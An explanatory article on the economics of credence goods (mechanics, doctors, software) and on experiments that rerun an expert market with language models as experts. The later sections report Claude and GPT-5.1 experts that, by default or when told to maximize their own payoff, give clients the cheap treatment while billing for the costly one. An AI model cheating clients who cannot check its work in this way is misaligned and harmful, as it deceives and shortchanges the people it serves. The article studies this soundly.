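# Credence goods and delegating work the delegator cannot evaluate

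## What a credence good is and how an expert can exploit it

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether she needed it, whether it was adequate or whether the seller supplied it at all. Medical treatment, legal advice and repairs are the usual examples. The buyer, or client, deals with an expert who diagnoses the problem and then earns money by fixing it. Darby and Karni (1973) coined the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and economists have since studied when experts cheat their clients and what stops them. People who delegate work to an AI agent (a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step work on a client's behalf) are often in the client's position, because they lack the knowledge or the time to check the result.

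Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in their survey *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a leaking car cooler. A driver brings in a car that drips coolant because either a gasket or the cooler itself has failed. She cannot tell which, but the mechanic can once he has looked. A new gasket is the cheap treatment, and it fixes only the minor problem, a failed gasket. A new cooler is the costly treatment, and it stops the leak in either case. Real garages deal with more than two faults and two repairs, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that many of their results still hold when there are more of each.

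### Search, experience and credence qualities

Darby and Karni extended a classification that the economist Phillip Nelson proposed in 1970. Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a shopper can inspect before she buys, from experience qualities, which she can determine only afterwards. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), he gave the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. Darby and Karni added the qualities that stay hidden even after use.

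Nelson was classifying qualities, and a single product can have all three kinds. A buyer can read the weight of a can of tuna on the label and learn its taste by eating it, but has to take it on trust that the crew spared the dolphins. A car repair also has all three. The driver can compare hourly rates before she picks a garage, and she will find out by driving whether the leak has stopped, but she may never find out whether the car needed a new cooler. "Credence good" is shorthand for a purchase in which a quality of this last kind matters a lot.

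The tuna and the repair pose different problems, although economists call both credence goods, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) warn in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. The shopper knows she wants dolphin-friendly tuna but cannot observe whether she got it. The driver can tell whether her car runs, but she does not know what it needed. Research on expert services, including their paper, is about the driver's problem.

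Dulleck and colleagues also contrast expert services with wine, their example of an experience good. A drinker gets more out of a better bottle, but a driver gets nothing extra out of a new cooler if a gasket would have stopped the leak. Any sufficient repair is worth the same to her, so she can't tell from driving the car that she bought more than she needed.

### What the client cannot tell

The driver may be ignorant of two separate things: what the car needed, and what the mechanic actually did. Crossing them gives four cases.

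| | The gasket had failed | The cooler had failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanic fits a gasket** | Car runs | Car leaks again |
| **Mechanic fits a cooler** | Car runs | Car runs |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the client is satisfied in three of the four cells. She learns both what the car needed and what it got only if it leaks again. If it runs, she could be in any of the other three cells. Seeing the new part would tell her what the car got (the row) but not what it needed (the column). *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) describes this situation, in which a consumer knows what she received but not whether something cheaper would have been enough.

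The table simplifies by assuming that the right repair always works and that a failure always means the repair was wrong. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons 1997) gives examples of outcomes that don't show whether the expert acted properly. Brake shoes that a garage changes too early work just as well as ones it had to change, and a patient does fine without a healthy appendix, so a good outcome leaves overtreatment undetected. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to hurt, so a toothache doesn't prove neglect, though it may make the patient suspect a dentist who did his job.

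### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

Some invented prices help distinguish the three harms. Suppose a gasket job costs the mechanic €50 in parts and time and he charges €80, while a new cooler costs him €300 and he charges €400.

Overtreatment means supplying more than the problem requires. If the gasket has failed and the mechanic fits a new cooler, the driver pays €320 more than she had to. Of that, €70 is extra profit for the mechanic, and the other €250 pays for parts and labour that benefit nobody.

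Overcharging means billing for more work than the expert supplied. For example, the mechanic replaces the failed gasket but bills the driver for a new cooler. The driver is again €320 worse off, but this time the mechanic keeps the full amount. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call this a pure transfer, at least in the short run, because it uses up no resources.

Undertreatment means supplying less than the problem requires. For example, the cooler has failed but the mechanic only fits a gasket, which may stop the dripping for a few days. The €50 of work is wasted, and the driver still has a broken car. At these prices, the mechanic would earn less from an honest bill for the gasket than from the proper repair, so he gains only if he also overcharges by billing for a cooler.

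Overcharging does harm in the longer run, because drivers who expect padded bills get extra opinions, put off repairs or stop going to garages. Dulleck and colleagues compare this with the market breakdown that George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers' distrust prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

The same prices explain why a cheating expert prefers one harm to another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer ask readers to imagine owning a garage whose customers cannot observe the repair and pay only if the car runs. In the example above, an owner who wants to cheat would earn €100 by fitting an unnecessary cooler but €350 by fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler, so he has no reason to fit the cooler. Overtreatment becomes tempting once the customer can see which part went in, because the owner then earns €100 on the cooler and only €30 on the gasket. A customer who starts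 checking the parts may therefore stop the false bill but get an unnecessary repair instead.

### Verifiability and liability

Many results in this literature depend on two conditions. One is verifiability, which means that the client can see, and if need be prove, which treatment the expert supplied, though not whether it was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with folk advice for achieving it, which is to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. Restorers of historic cars do something similar when they photograph each step. A driver with some technical knowledge could also check the old part for the defect and learn whether the replacement was necessary, but most drivers wouldn't be able to tell.

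Liability means that the expert must solve the problem, or pay if it stays unsolved. Warranties create this liability by contract. For doctors, Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the Hippocratic Oath and its legal counterpart as sources of liability.

Verifiability rules out overcharging, and liability rules out undertreatment. Neither rules out overtreatment by itself, because after an unnecessary replacement the leak has stopped and the new cooler is in the car. To prevent overtreatment, the theory relies on prices that leave the expert nothing to gain from the wrong recommendation. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey of experiments by Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), the standard prediction when both verifiability and liability are missing is that every client gets the lowest quality at the price of the highest, and clients who foresee this may stay away altogether.

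Both conditions are also hard to meet in practice. Kerschbamer and Sutter observe that verifiability requires proof of inputs, which is easy to fake or expensive to get. A garage can pass off a broken part from another car as the customer's. A patient cannot test what is in an infusion, and checking the quality of a breast implant usually means removing it. Liability requires proof of outcomes. A patient knows whether her chronic headache has gone, but a court has only her word for it. If a car breaks down weeks after an apparently successful repair, the cause may be the repair, an unrelated fault, or poor maintenance by the driver. A longer warranty covers more bad repairs, but it also makes the mechanic pay for breakdowns he did not cause.

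### Why the person who finds the fault also fixes it

A client can remove the mechanic's incentive to recommend an unnecessary cooler by buying the diagnosis from one mechanic and the repair from another. Clients mostly don't do this because it costs more. If a mechanic has to take the cooling system apart to find the leak, he can fit the new part while it is open, whereas a second mechanic would have to take it apart again. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), Chiu and Karni describe the problem Darby and Karni identified as having two ingredients: this saving and the gap in knowledge between expert and client. In medicine the saving can be large enough to rule out using separate providers, since a diagnosis that needs an invasive procedure may be impractical to repeat.

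The knowledge gap harms the client mainly when the expert has a stake in the diagnosis. Joint provision gives him one, since his diagnosis decides how much of his own work the client buys. It also weakens her position, because by the time she hears his recommendation she has paid for the diagnosis and would have to pay for another if she left. Some institutions separate diagnosis from treatment or sale. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite the separation of doctors from pharmacies, under which the person who prescribes a drug makes no profit from selling it.

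AI agents usually both decide what work is needed and do it. An agent that looks for a fault in a company's code will normally also write the repair, and an agent that researches a question also decides how much research the question needs. Whether anyone gains when an agent overstates the work needed depends on how the client pays.

### How far a client can judge an AI agent's work

Dulleck and colleagues put software among their prime examples of credence goods, next to repairs and medical treatment. How well a client can judge software depends on her means of checking it. If she has a complete test suite, meaning a set of automatic checks that run the program on every case she cares about and compare the results with the right answers, she can learn within minutes whether an agent's program is adequate. If she runs the tests before she accepts the work, adequacy is practically a search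 quality. The tests don't show whether ten changed lines would have done the job of the thousand she received, or whether the bill matches the work. A complete test suite is also hard to achieve. Test suites tend to cover security holes poorly, and they reveal little about how hard the next change to the program will be.

A literature review is much harder to judge. The client can check whether each cited article supports the sentence that cites it, which is tedious but possible. But she can find the articles the agent missed only by repeating the search herself. In the garage, undertreatment is the one case the driver can detect, because the car leaks again. An incomplete review gives no such sign, so the client may be satisfied in all four cells of the table, which puts her closer to the shopper with the tuna than to the driver.

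A legal memo falls somewhere in between. If it concludes that a contract clause would hold up in court, that conclusion is tested only if the parties end up in a dispute and a judge rules on the clause. That could take years, and many clauses never reach a judge. Because sound advice sometimes loses in court, even a defeat would be weak evidence against the memo, just as Emons's toothache is weak evidence against the dentist.

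Evidence about a medical answer comes sooner, but it is noisy. Someone asks an agent whether a headache needs a doctor, the agent says no, and the headache fades. Most headaches fade, so the outcome fits a correct answer and a lucky wrong one about equally well. If the answer was wrong and the illness serious, the patient may eventually find out, but possibly too late to help her.

These four jobs differ mainly in how quickly and reliably undertreatment comes to light. Excess work is hard for a lay client to detect in any of them. The ranking also depends on the client's expertise. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that there might be no credence goods problem for a customer who can make the diagnosis himself. A litigator who reads an agent's memo on her own specialty is in much the same position,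 but her client can no more judge the memo than a lay car owner can judge a mechanic's diagnosis.

### When the expert does not know either

In the basic model of a credence good, a mechanic who inspects a car always learns which part has failed, and the only question is whether he will act on what he knows. In a footnote, Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside experts who differ in their ability to diagnose or treat, and experts whose diagnostic effort the client cannot observe. They consider these problems less specific to credence goods, though no less important. Other economists have studied them, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review work on experts who can find out what a client needs only by putting in effort she cannot observe.

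The simplification matters because the safeguards can fail when an expert makes an honest mistake. Suppose a mechanic mistakes a failed gasket for a failed cooler. He fits a new cooler, bills for it and puts the old one in the trunk. Verifiability holds because the driver can confirm that he replaced the cooler, and liability does not apply because the leak has stopped. She has still paid for a cooler she did not need. Prices that remove his incentive to lie would not have helped her, because he believed his diagnosis.

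An AI agent may be in this mechanic's position much of the time. When it produces a faulty memo, it may not be withholding a correct one or profiting from the error in a way that a better contract could prevent. Economists designed most of the safeguards for credence goods against experts who know the truth and hide it. It is still unclear which of these safeguards protect the client when the expert doesn't know the truth.

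## When prices alone keep an expert honest

When an expert knows what his client needs, the right price list can be enough to make him act on that knowledge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved this for a simple market in 2006. In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues tested it on 936 students and confirmed only part of the result. Making experts liable for unsolved problems helped a great deal, but letting clients see what they had received hardly helped.

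### The market and its assumptions

Each expert posts two prices, one for a cheap treatment and one for a costly one. The client compares the prices and either picks an expert or stays out of the market. The expert she picks diagnoses her problem, always correctly, then supplies one of the two treatments and charges one of his two prices. The client doesn't know which treatment she needs, but she knows what each one costs the expert, so she can work out from his prices what he will be tempted to do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that her knowledge of these costs is a very strong assumption.

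The numbers below come from the experiment. A client has either the minor or the major problem, each with probability one half. Solving either problem is worth 10 to her, and a treatment that fails is worth nothing. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the costly one costs him 6. A client or expert who doesn't trade gets 1.6.

An expert who always supplies the right treatment spends an average of 4 per client and creates a value of 10, leaving a gain of 6 for him and the client to share. If he gives everyone the cheap treatment, half his clients keep their problem and the average gain is only 3. If he gives everyone the costly treatment, the average gain is 4.

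Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone lead to honest treatment under three conditions:

- Clients are alike, in that they all have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on a solution.
- A client who has heard the recommendation has to go through with the treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that this commitment binds the expert too, who must treat her at his posted price even if he loses money.
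- The market has either liability or verifiability.

### Prices with neither safeguard

When several experts compete without liability or verifiability, each earns most by providing the cheap treatment and charging the higher of his posted prices, whatever those prices are. A client who foresees this expects a one-in-two chance of receiving 10, so the treatment is worth 5 to her before she pays the higher price. Since she can have 1.6 by staying out, she will pay at most 3.4. The experiment allowed only whole-number prices, so the price falls to 3. Every client then gets the cheap treatment and has an expected payoff of 2.

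At that price, the expert makes 1 on each client, less than the 1.6 he could get by doing nothing. He therefore gains from trading only if he attracts at least two clients. If each expert can see only one, no price is acceptable to both sides and the market shuts down.

(Strictly, competing experts randomize a little. In this equilibrium each posts 3 about 84% of the time and otherwise asks a price that no client would accept. The competitive prices of 3 and 7 and of 5 derived below are likewise the most common prices in an equilibrium where experts sometimes ask 1 more.)

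### Prices when the client can see the work

Under verifiability the expert has to bill for the treatment he supplied, so he will favour whichever treatment has the larger markup, meaning price minus cost. The two markups are equal only if the costly treatment is dearer by exactly the difference in cost, here 4. Hold the cheap treatment at 3 and vary the other price:

| Price of cheap / costly treatment | Expert's profit on cheap / costly | What he supplies | What the client expects |
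|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 | Always the cheap one | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | Whichever she needs | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 3 / 8 | 1 / 2 | Always the costly one | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Raising the price of the costly treatment from 6 to 7 makes the client better off by 3, because it stops the expert from undertreating her. An expert with unequal markups can therefore always switch to equal ones, leave his clients better off and keep part of the gain. Once every expert has done so, they undercut one another until the markup falls to 1, giving prices of 3 and 7. An expert without rivals would also choose equal markups, but would charge 6 and 10, leaving the client with a payoff of 2.

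With equal markups, the expert earns 1 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no financial reason to prefer either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer resolve this by assuming that an indifferent expert does the right thing and that everybody knows he will, an assumption that turned out to matter in laboratory experiments.

### Prices when the expert must solve the problem

Under liability without verifiability, each expert in effect charges a single price. He has to supply the costly treatment for a major problem. For a minor one he supplies the cheap treatment but still bills the higher price, like the garage owner whose customers cannot observe the repair. Clients expect this, so they ignore the lower price.

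The expert's average cost is 4, and competition brings the single price down to 5. The client always has her problem solved and expects a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5, the same as under verifiability. The expert makes 3 on each minor problem and loses 1 on each major one, so clients with minor problems subsidize those with major ones.

With both safeguards in place, the price list matters less. Overtreatment is the only harm left, and the expert has no reason to overtreat as long as the markup on the costly treatment is no larger than on the cheaper one. Prices of 4 and 7 would work, as would 5 and 6.

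Dulleck and Kerschbamer find similar lists in real markets. Many garages set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate, which the two economists interpret as a possible sign of equal markups. This interpretation fits busy garages best, because time spent on an unnecessary job could have gone to another paying customer. When the mechanics are idle, a longer job earns the garage more. Taxis have both safeguards, because the meter records the trip and the passenger pays on arrival. A fixed charge plus a metered rate makes short trips relatively profitable, which discourages detours, but at quiet times a driver gives up almost nothing by taking a detour and still earns the metered rate. Fixed fares to the airport remove this incentive.

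### What breaks when an assumption fails

When clients differ, an expert with market power has a reason to treat some of them badly. Suppose a single expert works under verifiability, and half his clients have a one-in-four chance of the major problem while the others have a three-in-four chance. He can't tell them apart before the diagnosis. If he serves everyone honestly, he can charge at most 5 for the cheaper treatment and 9 for the costly one without losing the high-risk clients, and he makes 3 per client. He earns more by offering two price lists. The first has equal markups, with prices of 7 and 11, and low-risk clients accept it because they expect to pay 8 on average. The second gives everyone who chooses it the costly treatment for 8. High-risk clients choose it because they would pay 10 on average under the first list. The expert now makes 5 on each low-risk client and 2 on each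 high-risk client, or 3.5 on average, and a quarter of the high-risk clients get a costly treatment they didn't need.

These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive. In *Too Much or Too Little?*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) describe such an expert as discriminating by how much advice he offers. If clients differ in how much they value a solution rather than in their risk, the harm is undertreatment. In both cases, the harm disappears when experts compete on price.

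The price list that keeps the expert honest in this example also depends on the client's commitment to accept the treatment. A low-risk client who learns that she has the major problem owes 11 for a treatment worth 10 to her, so she would rather leave. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review work by Fong and others (2014) on a single expert whose clients can refuse treatment. Equal markups may then not be feasible, and for some combinations of risks and values the expert earns most by overtreating or undertreating everyone.

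Under liability, cheap second opinions can leave clients paying more. Suppose competition has pushed the single price down to the average cost of 4, and each visit costs the client 1 in time and diagnosis. Going to an ordinary expert then costs her 5 in total. A newcomer offers the cheap treatment for 2.50 and sets a prohibitive price for the costly one, so that clients with major problems leave. A client who tries him first pays 1 for the visit and then, with equal probability, either 2.50 for the cheap treatment or another 5 elsewhere. Her average total is 4.75, so everyone tries him first. The ordinary experts are left with the major problems and have to charge 6. Once rivals have pushed the newcomer's price down to 2, clients pay 5.50 on average, more than the original 5, because half of them pay for two diagnoses.

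With these numbers, the newcomer can enter the market whenever a visit costs less than 2. Asher Wolinsky described this kind of specialization in 1993, giving the example of backyard garages that do minor repairs alongside dealers that do everything. This specialization doesn't happen under verifiability, where each treatment sells at close to its cost and clients with minor problems don't subsidize anyone.

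The expert's commitment to treat every client he diagnoses also matters under liability. At a price of 5 he loses 1 on every major problem, so if he could turn clients away after the diagnosis, he would keep only those with minor problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that the competitive price would then be 6, the cost of the expensive treatment, which leaves the client with 4.

### The experiment

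Dulleck and colleagues varied four things independently: liability, verifiability, whether clients could choose among experts, and whether they could recognize an expert they had dealt with before. This made 16 versions of the market, and each student took part in only one. They played in groups of eight, four as experts and four as clients, and kept their roles for 16 rounds. Experts could post any whole-number prices from 1 to 11. After each round, each client learned her payoff and could work out from it whether her problem was solved and what she had paid. Students earned €14 on average.

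When the computer assigned each client to one expert, theory predicted no trade without either safeguard. Under each of the other three arrangements, it predicted that every client would trade and receive the right treatment. The table shows the results for markets in which clients could not recognize experts.

| Safeguard | Experts to choose from | Clients who traded | Possible gains realized | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging |
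|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Neither | 4 | 73% | 13% | 73% | 8% | 79% |
| Verifiability | 1 | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | – |
| Verifiability | 4 | 88% | 34% | 53% | 13% | – |
| Liability | 1 | 82% | 84% | – | 3% | 75% |
| Liability | 4 | 99% | 92% | – | 6% | 70% |
| Both | 1 | 82% | 81% | – | 3% | – |
| Both | 4 | 98% | 88% | – | 12% | – |

Undertreatment is measured as a share of the clients who traded and had major problems, and overtreatment as a share of those who traded and had minor problems. Overcharging is the share who paid the higher price among clients who had a minor problem and received a cheap treatment. A dash marks a harm that the rules made impossible.

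With assigned experts, verifiability made no significant difference to trade or to the share of possible gains realized. Liability raised that share from 18% to 84%. Without liability, clients earned about 1 on average and would have done better by never trading. They learned this slowly. After a round in which the treatment had worked, 57% of clients traded again, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

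The market with neither safeguard also did better than the theory predicted. There, 27% of experts supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating each time a client had the major problem.

### Why liability worked and verifiability did not

The obvious explanation is that experts rarely posted equal markups, which appeared in only about 4% of the price lists under verifiability. About 95% of the lists made undertreatment the more profitable choice. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one, which give each side 3 on average if the expert is honest. But the expert makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the costly one, so a client who accepts these prices is relying on him to forgo the extra 2 when the client needs the costly treatment.

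Dulleck and colleagues don't think this settles the question, because it doesn't explain why experts chose such prices. And even when experts posted equal markups, they gave clients with minor problems the costly treatment 40% of the time, though they gained nothing from it.

A concern for fairness could explain both the overtreatment and the choice of prices. Take the most common equal-markup list, 4 and 8. If a client with a minor problem gets the cheap treatment, she ends up with 6 and the expert with 2. If he gives her the costly treatment, they both end up with 2. An expert who dislikes earning less than his client can therefore reduce her payoff to match his at no cost to himself. This behavior is hard to explain if experts are purely selfish. An expert who wants an equal split also has a reason to post 6 and 8 instead.

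Not all experts were envious, and some gave up money to help their clients. When neither safeguard applied and the prices were 6 and 8, an expert facing a major problem could supply the cheap treatment, bill 8 and make 6, while the client lost 8. Honest treatment would leave them with 2 each, so the expert could give up 4 to save the client 10. A 2009 version of the paper compared a selfish model with one in which experts care about treating clients properly. Where the models' predictions differed, the second fitted the behaviour better.

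Mixed motives of this sort shift outcomes in opposite directions in the two markets. With neither safeguard, the outcome predicted for selfish experts is the worst possible, so spiteful experts can't make it worse and kind ones improve it. Under verifiability with equal markups, the predicted outcome is the best possible, so kind experts can't improve it, but spiteful ones can harm customers without losing profit.

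Liability is robust to both. The expert can't undertreat, and since he can bill the higher price anyway, an unnecessary costly treatment would cost him 4 and leave the client's payoff unchanged. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck later developed this account theoretically and supported it with a laboratory experiment that sorts experts by their attitudes to the other side's payoff. Only a minority behaved as the selfish model predicts. How well verifiability works therefore depends on the expert's attitude to his client's payoff, which is again an open question when the expert is a language model.

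Clients may also have contributed. Undertreatment causes a client a loss that she notices, whereas overcharging only shrinks her gain and goes unnoticed. If people avoid markets where they can see themselves being cheated, they will stay away when there is no liability and keep trading when there is, even though experts under liability overcharged 75% of the clients they could. Overcharging also cost clients little, because the two prices were usually only 1 or 2 apart.

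Overtreatment is rare in the laboratory, but that result is a poor guide to medicine, where overtreatment seems to be the bigger problem. Dulleck and colleagues point to several differences. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and an outside body may set them so that the costly treatment earns more. Insurers pay much of the bill, so patients have less reason to object. Real diagnosis is also imperfect, and doctors tend to overtreat when they may be sued for undertreatment.

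### What price competition did

When clients could choose among four experts, prices fell by about two points and trade rose under every arrangement. How much clients gained depended on the safeguard. Their average payoff, counting those who stayed out, can be set against the predictions derived above:

| Safeguard, with four competing experts | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.21 |
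| Verifiability | 5 | 2.18 |
| Liability | 5 | 4.56 |

With liability, competition had nearly all the effects that the theory predicted, mostly at the experts' expense. Experts earned an average of 1.23, less than the 1.6 they could have had by not trading. With neither liability nor verifiability, competition led clients to trade more often but did not protect them better. Undertreatment was 73%, compared with 53% when experts were assigned, though the difference was not statistically significant. The average high price that clients accepted was 5.73, below the expert's cost of 6 for the major treatment, so an expert who treated a major problem properly at that price lost money.

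Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) tested this more directly in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*. They kept the same costs and values, left out both safeguards, and let clients recognize the experts they had dealt with. In some groups experts set their own prices, and in others the experimenters fixed them. Undertreatment and overcharging were both significantly more common when experts competed on price. Experts who had undertreated clients offered lower prices in later rounds, and in the early rounds clients returned to them more often than under fixed prices. Showing every client each expert's full record with all clients did not reliably reduce cheating.

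Fixing prices doesn't always help. Mimra and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Dulleck and others in which experts had no reputation to protect and the market did better when experts could set their own prices.

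## The same market with language models as experts

Two studies have rerun the 2011 market with language models as experts. Both keep its costs, its values and its groups of four experts and four clients, but an expert without clients earns nothing instead of the 1.6 the students got. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert, mostly with human clients. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients. Both models cheated by default, but a one-line instruction often stopped them.

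### Human clients and a model expert

Erlei first recruited about 300 people online to act as experts and about 300 to act as clients. Each played one round under each arrangement, and clients learned how experts had treated them only at the end, so experts could not build reputations. He then had new clients choose among experts run by Claude. He told the model in its prompt that a real person would receive its earnings, that its choices affected what real clients were paid, and that its only objective was to maximize its own payoff. The clients knew they were dealing with a language model.

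| Safeguard | Expert | Clients who traded | Share of possible income reached | Clients' share of that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Human | 66% | 61% | 70% |
| Neither | Claude | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| Verifiability | Human | 66% | 65% | 73% |
| Verifiability | Claude | about 52% | 39% | 56% |
| Liability | Human | 78% | 84% | 66% |
| Liability | Claude | 78% | 84% | 38% |

Income here includes the 1.6 that a client gets for staying out, so a market without any trade would still reach 27%.

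Most of the human experts were honest, though between 15% and 20% overcharged and about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four clients. They were much more honest than the students of 2011, who undertreated 73% of major problems when they competed without safeguards, so how badly the model compares with people depends a good deal on which people it is compared with. With neither safeguard in place, Claude gave every client the cheap treatment and billed for the costly one. At its prices of 3 and 5, a client who accepted could expect 5 − 5 = 0. Clients as a group averaged 0.90, well below what they would have had by staying out of the market.

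Liability raised trade and total income to the human level, but the income was divided differently. Claude posted prices of 4 and 8 and always charged 8, so the client got 2 of the average gain of 6.

The verifiability result bears most directly on the theory. In one version of the experiment, Erlei put 300 observations from the human market into the model's prompt. Claude then posted equal-markup prices of 4 and 8, and 67% of clients traded, as many as with human experts. A client who reasons as Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume would expect honest treatment at those prices and an average payoff of 4. But Claude always supplied the cheap treatment, so her average payoff was 1. Claude gained nothing by undertreating, since it earned 2 per client either way. Its behavior conflicts with the theory's assumption that an expert who earns the same from either treatment will provide the one the client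 needs.

When the model could undertreat them, clients were warier of it than of human experts, except when it posted equal markups. They had reason to be wary of this model in every case. Such wariness can't be counted on in general. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds that people underuse good systems in some settings and rely too much on deficient ones in others.

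### Showing clients the model's instructions

Erlei also let the human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. A large majority did so, even when the only objective available was to maximize the expert's payoff. When experts could choose the objective themselves, delegation rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. They most often chose to maximize either their own payoff or the total payoff of expert and client, while about 20% of those who delegated chose fairness between expert and client. The experts did not know that clients might see their choice, so they were not choosing generous objectives to attract clients.

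About 600 new clients then chose among these experts. All of them could see who had delegated, but only some could see the objective. With neither safeguard, the results were:

| Model's objective | Clients see it? | Clients who traded | Average income per client | Average income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
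| Always the expert's payoff | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's payoff | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts chose the model's objective and clients could see it, the market reached 74% of possible income, compared with 51% or 52% in the other three cases. The gain came from clients moving to different experts. When the objectives were hidden, 53% of clients went to a self-interested model, probably because it was cheaper. It posted prices of 3 and 5, while the model told to maximize total payoff posted 4 and 8. When the objectives were visible, the self-interested model's share fell to 11% and the total-payoff model's rose from 20% to 58%. Human experts who did the work themselves also lost clients, because clients could not see their objectives.

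The pattern was much the same under verifiability. Under liability, the differences between the four cases were not statistically significant, presumably because a client who knows her problem will be solved has less need to know the expert's goals.

The last row of the table is a problem for voluntary disclosure. With neither safeguard, experts earned most when a self-interested model worked for them and clients did not know it. And what clients saw in the experiment was always true, because Erlei was the one who showed it to them. In an ordinary market every expert would like to claim a generous objective, whatever the prompt contains, and Erlei expects clients to treat such claims as cheap talk unless a regulator stands behind them. (Whether disclosure by human advisers protects their clients is a separate matter with its own evidence.)

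An instruction to maximize total payoff rules out the wrong treatment but not overcharging, which leaves the total unchanged. A customer who is truthfully told that the expert has this objective can therefore still be overcharged. When Erlei ran the market with Claude on both sides, the expert with this instruction was honest without safeguards, but under liability it overcharged in 92% of cases. The expert told to care about fairness charged the honest price in 98% of cases.

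### GPT-5.1 on both sides

Erlei and Meub simulated 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of three market arrangements (verifiability, liability, or neither) and four versions of the expert's prompt. One version gave the expert no objective. The others told it to maximize its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the client, or to maximize their combined payoff. The clients never saw these instructions.

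With neither safeguard, the default expert and the self-interested expert always planned to supply the cheap treatment and bill for the costly one. Experts given either of the other two instructions almost never did. Only the total-payoff expert attracted clients, and almost all of them bought from it. It charged about 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the costly one, which leaves an honest expert with no profit. Under verifiability, it charged about 2 and 3 and lost 3 on each major problem it treated, which no business could sustain for long.

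Liability restored full trade under every instruction. The default and self-interested experts charged 8 for everything, and clients still bought because buying left them with 10 − 8 = 2, more than the 1.6 they would get by not buying. Under liability, a client can decide from that comparison alone, without guessing what the expert will do or working out from his prices what he will be tempted to do.

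Under verifiability she does have to work it out, and the model clients seem not to have done so. The average prices show this:

| Expert's instruction | Average prices | Profit on cheap / costly | What a client should expect | Clients who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 7 | 2 / 1 | Cheap treatment, payoff 1 | All |
| Own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 / 3 | Honest treatment, payoff 3 | None |

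Every client accepted the offer that was worth less than staying out, and none accepted the one that standard theory recommends. Erlei and Meub conclude that the clients reacted to how high the prices were and ignored what the markups implied about the expert's incentives. They also suggest that the clients did not expect an indifferent expert to be honest. That could explain the second row but not the first, where the expert had a clear reason to undertreat. The clients who refused prices of 5 and 9 were better off, because the self-interested expert would have undertreated them despite the equal markups, as Claude did at 4 and 8.

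### Sixteen rounds

In the longer simulations, the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. Erlei and Meub left out liability, which had already solved the problem in the one-round simulations. In half the conditions, clients could recognize an expert they had used before, but they learned nothing about how that expert treated other clients.

Repetition got clients to trade. Self-interested experts found almost no buyers at first, cut their prices and then attracted most of the clients. They did not become more honest. Undertreatment by default and self-interested experts stayed between 87% and 100% in every condition. Total income for the eight agents, per round, compares with an optimum of 24 and with 6.4 if nobody trades:

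| Expert's instruction | Neither safeguard | Neither, experts identifiable | Verifiability | Verifiability, experts identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Own payoff | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Fairness | 22.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Total payoff | 21.7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.2 |

The instruction mattered far more than the market rules. Experts told to value fairness or total payoff rarely undertreated anyone and came close to the optimum. Most of the gain went to clients, and without verifiability the experts told to value total payoff lost money on average. Experts told to value fairness gave the costly treatment to between 25% and 39% of clients with minor problems. This unnecessary treatment narrows the gap between client and expert, which may also be why envious human experts overtreated in 2011.

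Verifiability helped little because clients compared price levels rather than markups. Under verifiability, the default experts who found buyers listed the cheap treatment at about 2.7 and the costly one at about 5.5, which is below its cost. These markups show that such an expert will supply the cheap treatment to everybody, so the offer is worth about 2.3 to a client. A rival charging 3 and 7 would be offering 5, but both of his prices are higher, so clients who shop by price level would probably not choose him. In the theory, competition favors the expert whose prices give him no reason to cheat, but here it favored the cheapest, and clients concentrated on him. An expert with any clients usually had about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human market.

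### Why identifiable experts did better in one market and worse in another

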